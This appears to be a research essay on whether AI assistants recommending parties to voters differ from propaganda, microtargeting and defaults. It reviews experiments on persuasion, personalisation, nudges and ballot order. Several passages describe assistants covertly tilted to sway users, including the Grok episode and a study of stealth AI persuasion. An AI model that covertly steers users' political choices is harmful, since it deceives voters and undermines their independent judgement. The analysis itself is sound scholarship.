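Simon's bottlenecks also limit influence less when a voter asks an assistant for help. She has already given it her attention. She may have firm views about the president but none about the candidates for county judge. If she asks with the ballot in front of her, she has little time to forget or reconsider the answer before she votes.

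People still resist influence to some extent. Simon and Altay argue that people check what they hear against what they already know, and that they manage well enough with friends and colleagues who get things wrong. In a 2024 survey they cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, and only 27% trusted it for that purpose. Both figures are probably out of date.

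Controlling an assistant may not be enough to change opinions either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against its users' views on an economic policy. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. This is good evidence against one kind of hidden influence, but the study did not test what happens when a chatbot recommends a candidate to someone who asked for a recommendation.

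### Whether rivals would punish a tilted assistant

Sceptics can also argue that competition gives providers who want to keep their users a reason to be fair, since users can easily switch to a rival if an assistant gives slanted advice. Simon and Altay make a similar argument about news. Trusted outlets depend on their reputation, and Simon and Altay think it would usually be "a death sentence" for an outlet if a competitor exposed it for using AI to mislead its audience. They concede that an AI company might tilt its own system, out of political conviction or to please politicians, but they expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and that a public backlash and legal action would follow.

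Competition works like this only if users notice the bias. They noticed the change in Grok's answers because it was abrupt and concerned subjects that people argue about in public. If an assistant left a small party off every shortlist, few users would notice. Journalists and rival companies could find the omission by asking thousands of questions, but only if they thought to look. The critics worry most about the subtle attempts that Simon and Altay exclude.

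Users also have to object to bias. Simon and Altay themselves argue that people seek out sources that share their outlook. Conspiracy theorists distrust Wikipedia because they think it is biased, and Simon and Altay expect the same reaction to AI systems. If so, a provider that leans against its users' opinions will lose them to competitors, and one that leans towards them may gain users. The market could then resemble the one for newspapers, with a conservative assistant, a progressive one and several designed to avoid offending anyone. That would limit any single company's influence on an election, but it would not give voters impartial advice.

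### Why it rarely pays to study politics

The more hopeful reply begins with how little many voters know. Political scientists explain this by rational ignorance, an idea for which Atkinson and Saproza cite the economist Anthony Downs's work of 1957. Learning about parties and policies takes a lot of time, and one vote almost never changes the result. The selfish gain from studying is roughly

p × B − C

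where p is the chance that a better-informed vote changes who wins, B is what the better government would be worth to the voter, and C is the cost of her time. Suppose that p is 1 in 10 million and B is $1,000. Then p × B is a hundredth of a cent, and ten hours with the party programmes cost her far more than that.

The result is different for a voter who cares about other people. If the better government were worth $1,000 to each of 50 million citizens, a 1 in 10 million chance of bringing it about would be worth $5,000 in total, and the ten hours would be well spent. So rational ignorance explains why people have no selfish reason to study politics, but some may still do it out of duty or interest.

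The same reasoning weakens the argument that competition will keep assistants fair. A voter with no selfish reason to study the parties also has no selfish reason to check whether her assistant describes them fairly, so she may never learn that she should switch assistants.

Studies find that people who know less about politics tend to agree less with the party they support, so their views are less well represented. Political scientists call this agreement between voter and party congruence. Voters once had simpler guides, such as their class, their church or a lifelong attachment to a party, but these now decide the vote for fewer people.

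Voting advice applications reduce C, because answering a few dozen questions takes less time than reading several programmes. They have been in common use since about the mid-2000s, but they mostly attract the people who need them least. The typical user is young, highly educated and very interested in politics, and this has changed little as the tools have spread. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that even twenty minutes of someone's time is worth more than a hundredth of a cent, so the people who seek out a political questionnaire are mainly those who enjoy politics or feel that they should vote carefully.

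Atkinson and Saproza expect assistants to reach further than voting advice applications. Millions of people already use an assistant in a search engine or messaging app to ask about their health and money, so asking about an election takes almost no extra effort. They can use their own words, ask what an unfamiliar term means, and start from the issues they care about, whereas a voting advice application's designers choose the issues in advance. Atkinson and Saproza tested Gemini on German survey data, and in a slim majority of cases it named a party closer to the voter's views than the one the voter had chosen. People with less education and less interest in politics stood to gain more, although the advice also favoured some parties.

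Atkinson and Saproza think the major drawback is that an assistant has no published formula to check. The people who would gain most from the advice are also likely to be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### Persuasion by facts

Besides matching voters with parties, an assistant might change what voters think about the issues. Simon and Altay do not regard that as a threat in itself. They write that persuasion is essential to democracy because it lets a society settle disputes and make decisions without force. On a deliberative view of democracy, citizens should give one another reasons and change their minds when the reasons are good.

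AI seems to persuade largely by giving reasons. Simon reports that models are more persuasive when their answers contain more facts, and that tailoring the message to the individual adds little. In one experiment that he and Altay describe, conversations with an AI sharply reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme, so participants did not accept every argument the AI made. If AI does persuade this way, an assistant that answers a voter's question with relevant facts would be more like a well-informed friend than a propagandist.

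But Simon and Altay accept that AI can cherry-pick facts to support a dubious position. The volume of facts is also a problem. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage to how quickly it produces large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and length. Someone who receives twenty facts in ten minutes can check them all but will probably check only one or two. The defence is even weaker for an assistant that only names the best party, because it gives no reasons that the voter could check.

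### From phone bills to choice engines

Sunstein's defence of AI advice grew out of a proposal about shopping. In *Nudge*, he and Thaler suggested a scheme to help people record, evaluate and compare prices, and the Obama administration adopted a version of it under the name smart disclosure. Thaler and Tucker (2013), in *Smarter information, smarter Consumers*, expected new businesses to use the disclosed data. A phone company, for example, would give a customer her usage records in a file that computers can read. She would pass the file to an independent website, which would find the cheapest plan for her usage. They called these services choice engines. They expected firms that profit from confusing their customers to lose business, and thought regulators would then need to interfere less.

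In this design the adviser is independent of the seller, and anyone can build a rival engine from the same public data. Voting advice applications work similarly when parties submit their positions and the application publishes them. Outsiders have no such shared data for checking a general-purpose assistant's advice.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that AI could run much better choice engines, which the law might authorise or even require. They would supply missing information and correct for biases that lead people to leave their future selves worse off, as when a car buyer looks at the price and forgets about fuel costs. Because people care about different things, he insists that they stay free to reject the advice, and he expects personalisation to help the engines respect those differences. In an earlier article, *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) warns that the engines may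 have biases of their own and that self-interested companies may exploit users' biases, so he calls for legal safeguards.

Sunstein's scheme is meant for consumers and fits elections less well. A car buyer bears most of the consequences of a bad choice herself, whereas a vote mainly affects other people. Sunstein allows that an engine might nudge or require consumers to consider the harm they do to others, which makes sense for exhaust fumes. In an election, the engine would have to push its user to vote for a particular view of the public good, which is what the parties disagree about.

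### Whether help can replace judgement

*Brave New Nudge* is a reply to *Liberal AI* from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists. Most critics of choice engines worry that someone will misuse them, but this essay warns that they could do harm even if they work as intended. It relies on two of John Stuart Mill's arguments for freedom. The first is that people should choose for themselves because each knows her own circumstances best, an argument that weakens if an AI comes to know those circumstances better than she does. The second is that people develop judgement only by using it, as they develop muscles.

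Someone who accepts a recommendation engine's choice of car may get a better car than she would have picked, without weighing the options herself. Doing this once is harmless. If she does it for every important decision over ten years, she will lose the ability to tell when she should refuse the advice, even though she will still be free to refuse it.

The essay separates agency, the capacity to get what you want, from autonomy, which means setting your own standards for what to want. Sunstein's engines steer people towards what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases. Somebody has to decide what counts as a bias, and the Cosmos Institute argues that in practice the engine does. A preference for spending now over saving, for example, could be a weakness to correct or a considered view of how to live. As the user follows the advice, her tastes adapt to it without any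 coercion, until she wants what the engine recommends.

As evidence, the essay cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams taken without it. The study suggests that people can learn less when AI does the work for them, but the essay has no data on whether advice about parties makes citizens worse at judging politics.

Sunstein's view allows a partial reply. Mill's second argument requires people to exercise their judgement, but not on every purchase. Someone who lets a recommendation engine choose her insurance may have more time for decisions she cares about. In politics, rational ignorance suggests that many voters do not weigh the parties now, so an assistant would not be replacing their own deliberation.

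The charge that the engine sets the standard is harder to answer. Thaler and Sunstein's test is whether people end up better off by their own judgement, and if the engine has shaped that judgement, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the test is met. Sunstein could reply that parents, friends and advertisers shape preferences too, but that alone would not excuse the engine. He would do better to propose that people write down their priorities before they see any advice and compare later recommendations with the list. This would reveal a drift, but not whether the engine had led the user or she had changed her mind on her own.

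His legal safeguards would not help either, because they target deception, manipulation and self-interested designers. An engine that was built in good faith and did not deceive users, but made them passive, would still comply with these rules. Many people would accept that risk when choosing cars or insurance. It is more serious in elections if their authority comes from citizens' own judgement, because a closer match between voters and parties would not make up for losing that judgement.

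The Cosmos Institute expects people with strong habits of deliberation to use choice engines as tools, and everyone else to hand over their decisions. Atkinson and Saproza expect the least interested voters to gain the most from an assistant's advice. If both are right, the same voters would find parties closer to their views but get less practice in judging parties. An assistant that asked questions instead of giving verdicts, as Koralus proposes, could ease the conflict between these two effects. But answering questions would take more time, and these voters have little selfish reason to spend it.

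### The questions that divide the three views

The critics, the sceptics and the defenders of AI advice part ways on five questions, most of which evidence could help to settle:

1. Is a recommendation a distinct kind of influence, or is it campaigning by other means? If assistants work like advertisements and canvassers, the field experiments that found almost no effect apply to them too. If they work more like defaults, those experiments are a poor guide.
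2. How many people choose differently because of a tilt? In a close election the critics need only a few. The defenders need more, since advice cannot improve the match between voters and parties unless people follow it.
3. How many voters ask assistants about politics, and who are they? The answer determines how many votes a small effect adds up to, and whether the advice gets to people who would never open a voting advice application.
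4. Do assistants actually lean, and towards whom? An influential assistant that faithfully applied each voter's priorities would be close to what the defenders hope for.
5. Can people outside the company discover a tilt and make the provider correct it? The sceptics rely on exposure and backlash to keep providers honest. For the critics who object to domination, the answer matters even if no assistant leans.

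## How recommendations differ from propaganda and surveillance-based targeting

A voter can encounter the claim that Party A would suit her in a television advertisement, in a message a campaign sent to her phone based on what it knows about her, or in an AI assistant's answer when she asks for advice. The differences between these three routes determine how far the evidence on campaigns applies to assistants.

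Propaganda is mass communication meant to win support for a government, party or cause. Campaign advertising is a related, openly declared form of persuasion, and the one researchers can study best. Surveillance-based targeting uses data about individuals to decide whom to address, when, and with what message. Its political form, microtargeting, tailors campaign messages to individual voters.

| | Propaganda and campaign advertising | Surveillance-based targeting | AI recommendation |
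|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange? | The sender | The sender, at a moment the data suggest | Usually the user |
| Can people see the source's interest? | Usually, unless the sender hides | They may see the sponsor, but seldom why it chose them | Seldom |
| Do others see the same message? | Yes | Only the selected group | No, though every answer may lean the same way |
| Does it need personal data? | No | Yes | No |
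| Can a rival answer? | Yes, in public | Only if it finds out about the message | Hardly, because it does not see the conversation |
| What trace is left? | Public copies | Copies, if the platform or researchers keep them | A private log |

These are typical cases, and real ones can combine features from different columns. For instance, an assistant that remembers its user's earlier conversations may draw on a great deal of personal data.

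### The six differences in practice

Campaigns have to approach voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes the script used by Working America, whose canvassers knock on doors across the United States. They introduce themselves, ask which issue matters most to the voter, and then argue for a candidate on that issue. Digital advertisers also initiate contact, but Susser and colleagues point out that they can send a notification just when someone is likely to give in, whereas people see a billboard only when they drive past it. With an AI assistant, the user normally asks first. A provider could have its assistant bring up politics unprompted, as Grok did in May 2025 when it inserted claims about South Africa into conversations about baseball, but users notice this, and political bias is easier to hide in the answer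 to a question they asked.

Working America's canvassers also said whom they represented, so a voter who distrusted the organisation could discount what they told her. Sponsors of targeted advertisements often identify themselves too, but conceal why they reached a particular person. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people suspected of having depression, at the hours when they probably feel worst. The recipients can recognise the advertisement and see who placed it, but not how the psychiatrist chose the moment. An AI assistant's user knows which company runs it, but cannot tell from an answer whether that company has a stake in the recommendation.

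People who watch the same television channel see the same advertisement, whereas an assistant writes a new answer for each reader. Its answers can still lean the same way for everyone, and this may make the bias harder to spot. If two neighbours find that their assistants both recommended Party A, they might take the agreement as a sign that Party A is good.

An AI assistant can favor a party without using personal data, by ranking that party first for every user, just as a billboard shows everyone the same message. When an assistant does use personal details, the user has often supplied them herself to get advice that fits, for example by mentioning that she is a nurse with two children and a high rent. A data broker collects similar facts without her help and for someone else's purposes.

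A party can broadcast a reply to a rival's television advertisement the same week. It is harder to reply to a targeted message, which the party may never see, and harder still to reply to what an AI assistant tells a voter in private. The voter can ask the assistant for the other side, but the system that may have slanted the first answer also writes the rebuttal.

Outsiders can study political advertisements after a campaign because copies survive. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) used commercial records of advertising purchases to choose which presidential advertisements to test. Even targeted advertisements can be recovered. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) drew its examples from 1,552 political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK. By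 contrast, outsiders normally cannot read the logs of conversations with an AI assistant. They can ask the assistant the same question, but the answer may differ from the one voters got if the provider has changed the assistant's instructions since election day.

### What campaign messages achieve

The zero estimate that Simon and Altay cite for American general elections comes from Kalla and Broockman. They collected experiments in which real campaigns contacted some voters by mail, telephone, canvassing or advertising and left others alone. In the last two months before a general election, contact changed candidate choice by 0.13 percentage points on average, or about one voter in 800, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The most optimistic reading of the data was one in 175. Because earlier studies of face-to-face contact had been small, they then ran nine experiments of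 their own with Working America in 2015 and 2016, which also found no effect on average.

Their explanation is that, close to a general election, most voters already know each candidate's party and have heard the main arguments from both sides, so one more message adds little. Contact made months earlier sometimes changed minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had faded in the two studies that measured it again later.

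The average effect was 3.2 points for ballot measures, which carry no party labels and let citizens vote directly on a law. The average was larger for primaries, in which the candidates all belong to one party. It was 4.5 points, but the individual estimates varied so much that the true figure could be zero.

This pattern is a reason not to dismiss the influence of assistants based on the famous finding of zero effect. Voters have most reason to ask an assistant about a ballot measure they have never heard of or a primary in which the candidates sound alike, and in such contests even leaflets and phone calls seem to persuade voters. The same evidence suggests that a biased assistant would struggle to sway committed partisans in a general election, since they would still see party labels when they voted.

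Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Some participants watched campaign advertisements, and the rest watched one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Participants answered right after watching, so the effect on election day was probably smaller.

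Their main finding was that the effects varied little. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and it made little difference whether an advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate, or whether the viewer lived in a closely fought state. This weakens the case for microtargeting, which can only help if different people respond differently to different messages.

### How much personal data add

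Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this directly with 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote about 200 words in favour of a policy. Some people read a message that it had tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, some read one tailored to the wrong attributes, and some read a generic message. A control group read nothing. Averaged over four issues, support for the policy rose by

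- 6.20 percentage points after the generic message,
- 4.83 points after the correctly tailored message, and
- 3.12 points after the wrongly tailored message.

The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more attributes did not reliably help either. On sanctions against China, the generic message did clearly better, 11.94 points to 7.29. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have relied on stereotypes that put readers off, or that the best arguments for a policy have broad appeal.

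The experiment used the July 2023 version of GPT-4, and a newer model might tailor messages better. It also tested single messages rather than conversations, which give a system more information to use. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested both tailoring and conversation in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Their AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and they found no evidence that either method was more persuasive than a single generic message.

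Other researchers have found that targeting has an advantage. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, the most extensive evaluation is by Tappin and colleagues (2023), who found that choosing messages by people's demographic and political traits worked significantly better than other strategies, but only on some issues. In an example Kalla gives from that work, opinions on a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) shifted with or without targeting, while opinions on an immigration policy clearly shifted only with targeting.

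Simchon and colleagues matched advertisements to one personality trait, openness to new experiences. In two studies of real Facebook advertisements, people rated them as more persuasive when the style fitted their personality. The fit mattered less than half as much when ChatGPT had rewritten the advertisements for more open or less open readers. With the older GPT-3, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers calculate that matching could persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000, counting as persuaded anyone whose rating of an advertisement would cross the midpoint of a five-point scale. This figure is weak evidence of how many votes would change, because someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their vote.

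Telling people that an advertisement is tailored to them may not cancel its persuasive advantage. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies, and the tailored advertisements stayed more persuasive despite the warnings.

These experiments mostly test whether data can improve the message. Data can also help a campaign choose whom to contact, where the results are more impressive. Working America ran early experiments to learn which kinds of voters its canvassers could persuade, and then concentrated on them. A summary of Kalla and Broockman's research for the Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. The method found persuadable groups only in some elections,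 and it takes money and skill. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) criticises research on digital campaigns for relying on averages, which can miss effects within a targeted group. It concludes that efforts to discourage selected groups from voting probably do keep some of their members at home.

An AI assistant's provider would not have to collect data on everyone to find persuadable voters, because undecided people identify themselves by asking the assistant for advice. This may be the largest practical difference between an assistant and a targeted campaign.

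### Assistants that know their users

An assistant could still become more influential as it learns about a person. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to the previous days' conversations. Another group's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality. The control group's chatbot had no information about them.

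Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful, with ratings rising at about the same pace across groups. Personalisation did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. The researchers wonder whether people find a system intrusive when it seems to know too much too soon. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. They also mention that the personalised versions ran on different instructions, which may explain the result.

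People in every group then became more willing to take the advice. After five days, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Those in the control and memory groups had also become less comfortable asking other people.

The result suggests that habit matters more than profiling for political influence. This fits the finding of a 2025 paper in *Science* led by Hackenburg that personalising political arguments adds only a little to their effect. But the evidence is limited, because the participants were paid to talk about relationships, on topics the researchers had set. Every group also used a chatbot, so it is unclear how the answers would have changed over five days without one. Personalisation did have some effect in exploratory analyses, where people whose chatbot had a memory increased their disclosure of personal information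 more quickly and accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions.

### Why people resent campaigns but may not resent assistants

People often resist when they know somebody wants to change their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to talk to them about it. The campaign offered either to inform or to persuade them, through either a human or an AI chatbot.

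When outreach openly tried to persuade people, they felt their freedom was more threatened, by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. Using AI made the outreach less acceptable, by 0.58 and 0.55 points respectively, and harmed the reputation of the organisation behind it. It made no detectable difference to whether people would take part, but few were keen to begin with. People objected to AI even when the campaign offered only to inform, and if anything they objected more strongly then, at least in Britain.

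Participants judged a description of a campaign and never spoke to a chatbot. More importantly, the described campaign approached them and declared both its aims and its use of AI. Someone who asks an assistant about her ballot has chosen to consult an AI and is not dealing with an opposing campaign. The resentment that holds campaigns back may be much weaker with assistants, although the study did not test this.

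### What privacy law would leave untouched

Much earlier criticism of online influence assumed that its power came from surveillance. Susser and colleagues argue that constant data collection puts people's weaknesses "on permanent display", and a natural remedy is to restrict what companies may collect. If personal data add little to persuasion, that remedy would leave most of an assistant's potential influence intact, because a provider could bias its assistant the same way for every user and still comply with the strictest privacy law.

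Privacy law can still be useful despite these studies, because data may help a campaign find the right people even when they do not improve the wording. An assistant that remembers months of conversations also holds information about its user that no advertiser could learn from her purchases, and nobody has yet tested what a provider could do with such a record in an election. For now, the weak results for personalisation support Christiano's suspicion that secrecy and surveillance are not what sets algorithms apart.

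### Newspapers, search engines and human advisers

People have always relied on others to select and recommend, so if surveillance is not what makes AI recommendations special, something else must be. Newspaper editors decide what goes on the front page and which candidate to endorse. Search engines rank websites. Doctors, financial advisers and well-read friends tell people what they would do in their position.

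Individually, nearly every entry in the table's last column has a precedent. Patients start the conversation with their doctors, and it stays private. A financial adviser who earns a commission has an interest that her client may not see. What a friend says over dinner is hard to rebut and leaves no record.

AI assistants differ in kind from human advisers and newspaper editors because a provider can give private advice to millions of people and change all of it at once. A crooked financial adviser can mislead a few hundred clients, but anyone trying to bias a whole profession's advice would have to persuade thousands of people, some of whom would reveal the plan. A newspaper reaches millions, but its endorsements are public, so rivals can reply.

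Search engines, like AI recommendations, are controlled by a few companies and have long answered private questions for huge numbers of people. AI recommendations differ in degree, perhaps greatly, because they merge the results into one verdict, while a page of links at least shows the reader several publishers who may disagree with each other.

People may also defer to assistants more readily than to human authorities. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and Verberne (2026) had an assistant argue against experts' recommendations on everyday decisions that people knew little about. Their results suggest that people are more likely to side with the assistant than with the expert, even when the assistant has not adapted its answers to them. Everyday decisions are very different from choosing a government, but this deference is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat an assistant's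 advice as they treat a campaign leaflet.

The field experiments on campaigns are therefore a poor guide to how undecided people respond when they ask for help with an unfamiliar choice and see one option marked as best. The closest precedents are search rankings, ballot order and defaults.

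## What defaults, ordering and search rankings do to choices

Defaults have the largest measured effects of these precedents. The most famous example is organ donation. Some European countries treat residents as donors only if they sign up, and others treat everyone as a donor unless they opt out. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared the two groups in 2003. In Germany, where people had to opt in, 12% counted as donors, compared with more than 99% in neighbouring Austria, where they had to opt out.

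The Austrian figure counts everyone who has not objected, including people who have never thought about it. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, complains that popular accounts misread such figures, for instance as the share of people willing to donate. Actual donation rates differed far less than consent rates. Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules, after allowing for differences in religion, education and medical facilities. Donation also depends on whether families object and how well hospitals organise transplants. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed the later evidence and concluded that opt-out countries have higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation, but that the default is one influence among many.

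*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports that Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was to be an organ donor, 82% chose to donate, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate. When people had to choose with no default, 79% chose to donate. The default that went against most people's preference therefore lowered the share of donors by 37 points, while the one that matched it added only three. These answers were hypothetical, but defaults also affect decisions about real money. White cites research in which 86% of new employees joined a pension plan that enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

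### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Every study compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. The default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. Results varied widely. Ten datasets showed no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. The average overstates what a single default usually does compared with no default, because each study compared two opposite defaults.

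Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Effort.** Keeping the default takes less work than evaluating the alternatives and switching.
- **Implied endorsement.** People take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- **Reference point.** People treat the default as something they already have. Giving it up feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

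Two trained raters, using only the study designs, judged how strongly each explanation applied. Defaults had larger effects where the design suggested an endorsement or made the default look like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

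An AI assistant's "best option" most resembles an implied endorsement, except that the assistant states it openly. It is not strictly a default, because a voter who ignores it has not voted for anyone, whereas an employee who ignores the pension form is enrolled in the plan. The assistant saves the voter the effort of comparing the parties, and the party it recommends may become the reference point against which she judges the others, but it doesn't make the others harder to vote for. An assistant that also acts for its user can set true defaults, for example by ordering a laptop unless the user objects.

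Endorsement works only if people trust the endorser. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them. A provider that people suspect of political bias may therefore have little sway over them, while one with a reputation for neutrality could have a lot of influence.

### How large is the average nudge?

Many other nudges are weaker than defaults, and researchers disagree about how much weaker. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of over 2 million people and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Critics replied that the published studies were a biased sample.

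Publication bias arises when journals prefer striking results, or when researchers don't bother to write up disappointing ones. Suppose ten teams each test a reminder letter that really raises the use of a public service by 2 percentage points. Their trials are small, so chance scatters the results:

−8, −5, −3, −1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 11 and 13 points.

The average of all ten studies is 2 points, the true effect. If journals publish only the last two, readers will see two studies agreeing on an effect of about 12 points, six times the true one. Large trials would all have come out close to 2. A common sign of publication bias is therefore that small published studies report bigger effects than large ones, and statisticians use such patterns to estimate what went unpublished.

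In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues applied one such correction to the same data, and the average fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022) and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

The corrected results are less clear for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults. In the analysis by Maier and colleagues, the average effect of these nudges fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.43. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their pessimism, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their average, but warned that their test is unreliable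 when results vary so much. White notes that recent research has found default effects to be smaller and less consistent. So defaults probably work, but 27 points is too much to expect from a new one.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero averages. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, and the corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, an average close to zero implies that many nudges backfired in unpublished studies. The data fit that account, but they also fit one in which backfiring is rare, most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Without assuming a bell curve, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 among the positive results, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60). This supports the claim that some nudges work, but it does not predict how a new nudge will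 perform, because the calculation leaves out nudges that had no effect or backfired.

The average also combines very different interventions. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more when served bigger portions. The number is so high partly because everyone who finished the dish got the same score, which made the standard deviation used to calculate the effect small. Replication Index also questions whether serving people more food is a nudge.

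Two later reviews of meta-analyses found similar results. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, gathered 269 meta-analyses of nudges, financial incentives and training in decision skills. The average effect was 0.17 before correction for publication bias and 0.06 after it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis by Hu and colleagues of 14 meta-analyses of nudging. The average effect there was 0.27, which stayed about the same under one correction but fell to almost zero under another. Hu and colleagues point out that such corrections can overcorrect.

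### Counting every trial

The dispute over missing studies is easier to settle with a complete record of trials. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. They compared these trials with a sample from academic journals to see how much published results exaggerate the effects of nudges.

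| | Average rise in take-up | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| All trials by the two nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

The 126 nudge-unit trials covered 23 million people, so their average is far more precise than that of the academic trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the two averages to selective publication, which distorted the academic average more because those trials were small. Most of the rest reflects differences in the nudges.

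Removing one doubtful paper lowers the academic average from 8.7 points to 6.4. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, examined an experiment in the paper in which telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same seemed to raise the organic share from 25% to 76%. The shoppers would probably have seen the prices anyway, and the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the comparison group.

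The nudge-unit figure is the better estimate of what a modest change in presentation does when an organisation applies it to large numbers of people. It does not cover defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded trials that changed a default from the nudge-unit sample. It also does not measure votes, and getting someone to use a service she already wants may be easier than getting her to switch parties. Even so, an effect of 1.4 points would be slightly larger than the 1% shift assumed in the earlier example of the undecided voters.

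### First place on the ballot

Some places decide the order of names on the ballot by lottery, which makes it possible to test directly how order affects votes. California draws the letters of the alphabet at random and lists candidates in the resulting order. *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) uses these lotteries to study 23,000 local elections over three decades. The draw takes place after candidates have registered, so strong candidates cannot choose races in which they will be listed first. Any consistent advantage for the first name must therefore come from its position.

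Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant, whose research Kellogg Insight describes, found that candidates listed first on the ballot in California's city council and school board elections won office four to five percentage points more often than they would have if order had no effect. The usual explanation is that voters read down the list and stop at the first acceptable name, but Meredith and Salant concluded that this does not fully account for their results. In *Alphabet Soup* (2026), Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard studied more than 29,000 local elections in the state and found that all candidates gained from being listed first, with non-white candidates gaining significantly more than white ones.

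Ballot position matters less when voters have more useful information to guide their choice. In California's statewide general elections, where ballots show each candidate's party, being listed first made no detectable difference to major-party candidates. It did help candidates for nonpartisan offices, and in primaries it helped everyone. The political psychologist Jon Krosnick, however, has argued that being listed first can help even presidential candidates. Firoozi and Carney find a similar pattern within local elections. Consistent with rational ignorance, order matters more when information is harder to get and less when voters have more to gain from paying attention.

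A simple formula shows why party labels make such a difference:

average effect = share of voters with nothing else to go by × effect on those voters

Suppose that being listed first on the ballot raises a candidate's support by 20 percentage points among voters who have no other basis for choosing. If party labels leave only 5% of voters in that position, the candidate gains 1 point overall. If there are no labels and 40% of voters are in that position, she gains 8 points. The overall gain is larger in the second case because there are more uninformed voters, although they react to the order in the same way. Firm preferences also reduce the effect, since voters who have already chosen a candidate look for that name wherever it appears.

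Partisan voters may use the order of names to guess a candidate's party when the ballot doesn't show it. In *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025) studied judicial elections in North Carolina, where some races on a ballot showed the candidates' parties and others did not. A Democrat who sees Democrats listed first in the labelled races may assume that the first name in an unlabelled race is a Democrat too. If a Republican is listed first there, she votes for the wrong party. Similar mistakes by Republicans can cancel hers out in the totals, so the result may look normal even though many people have voted against their own intentions.

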